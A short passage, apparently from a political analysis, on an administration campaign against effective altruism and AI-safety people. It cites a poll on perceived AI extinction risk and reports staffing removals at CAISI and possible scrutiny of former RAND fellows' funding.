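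The campaign has not obviously changed public opinion. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. The campaign may matter more to people looking for federal jobs. The administration had already removed Collin Burns from the top post at CAISI within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. A former RAND fellow could now face similar questions about who paid their stipend, and might not know the answer, since RAND pools its donors' money.
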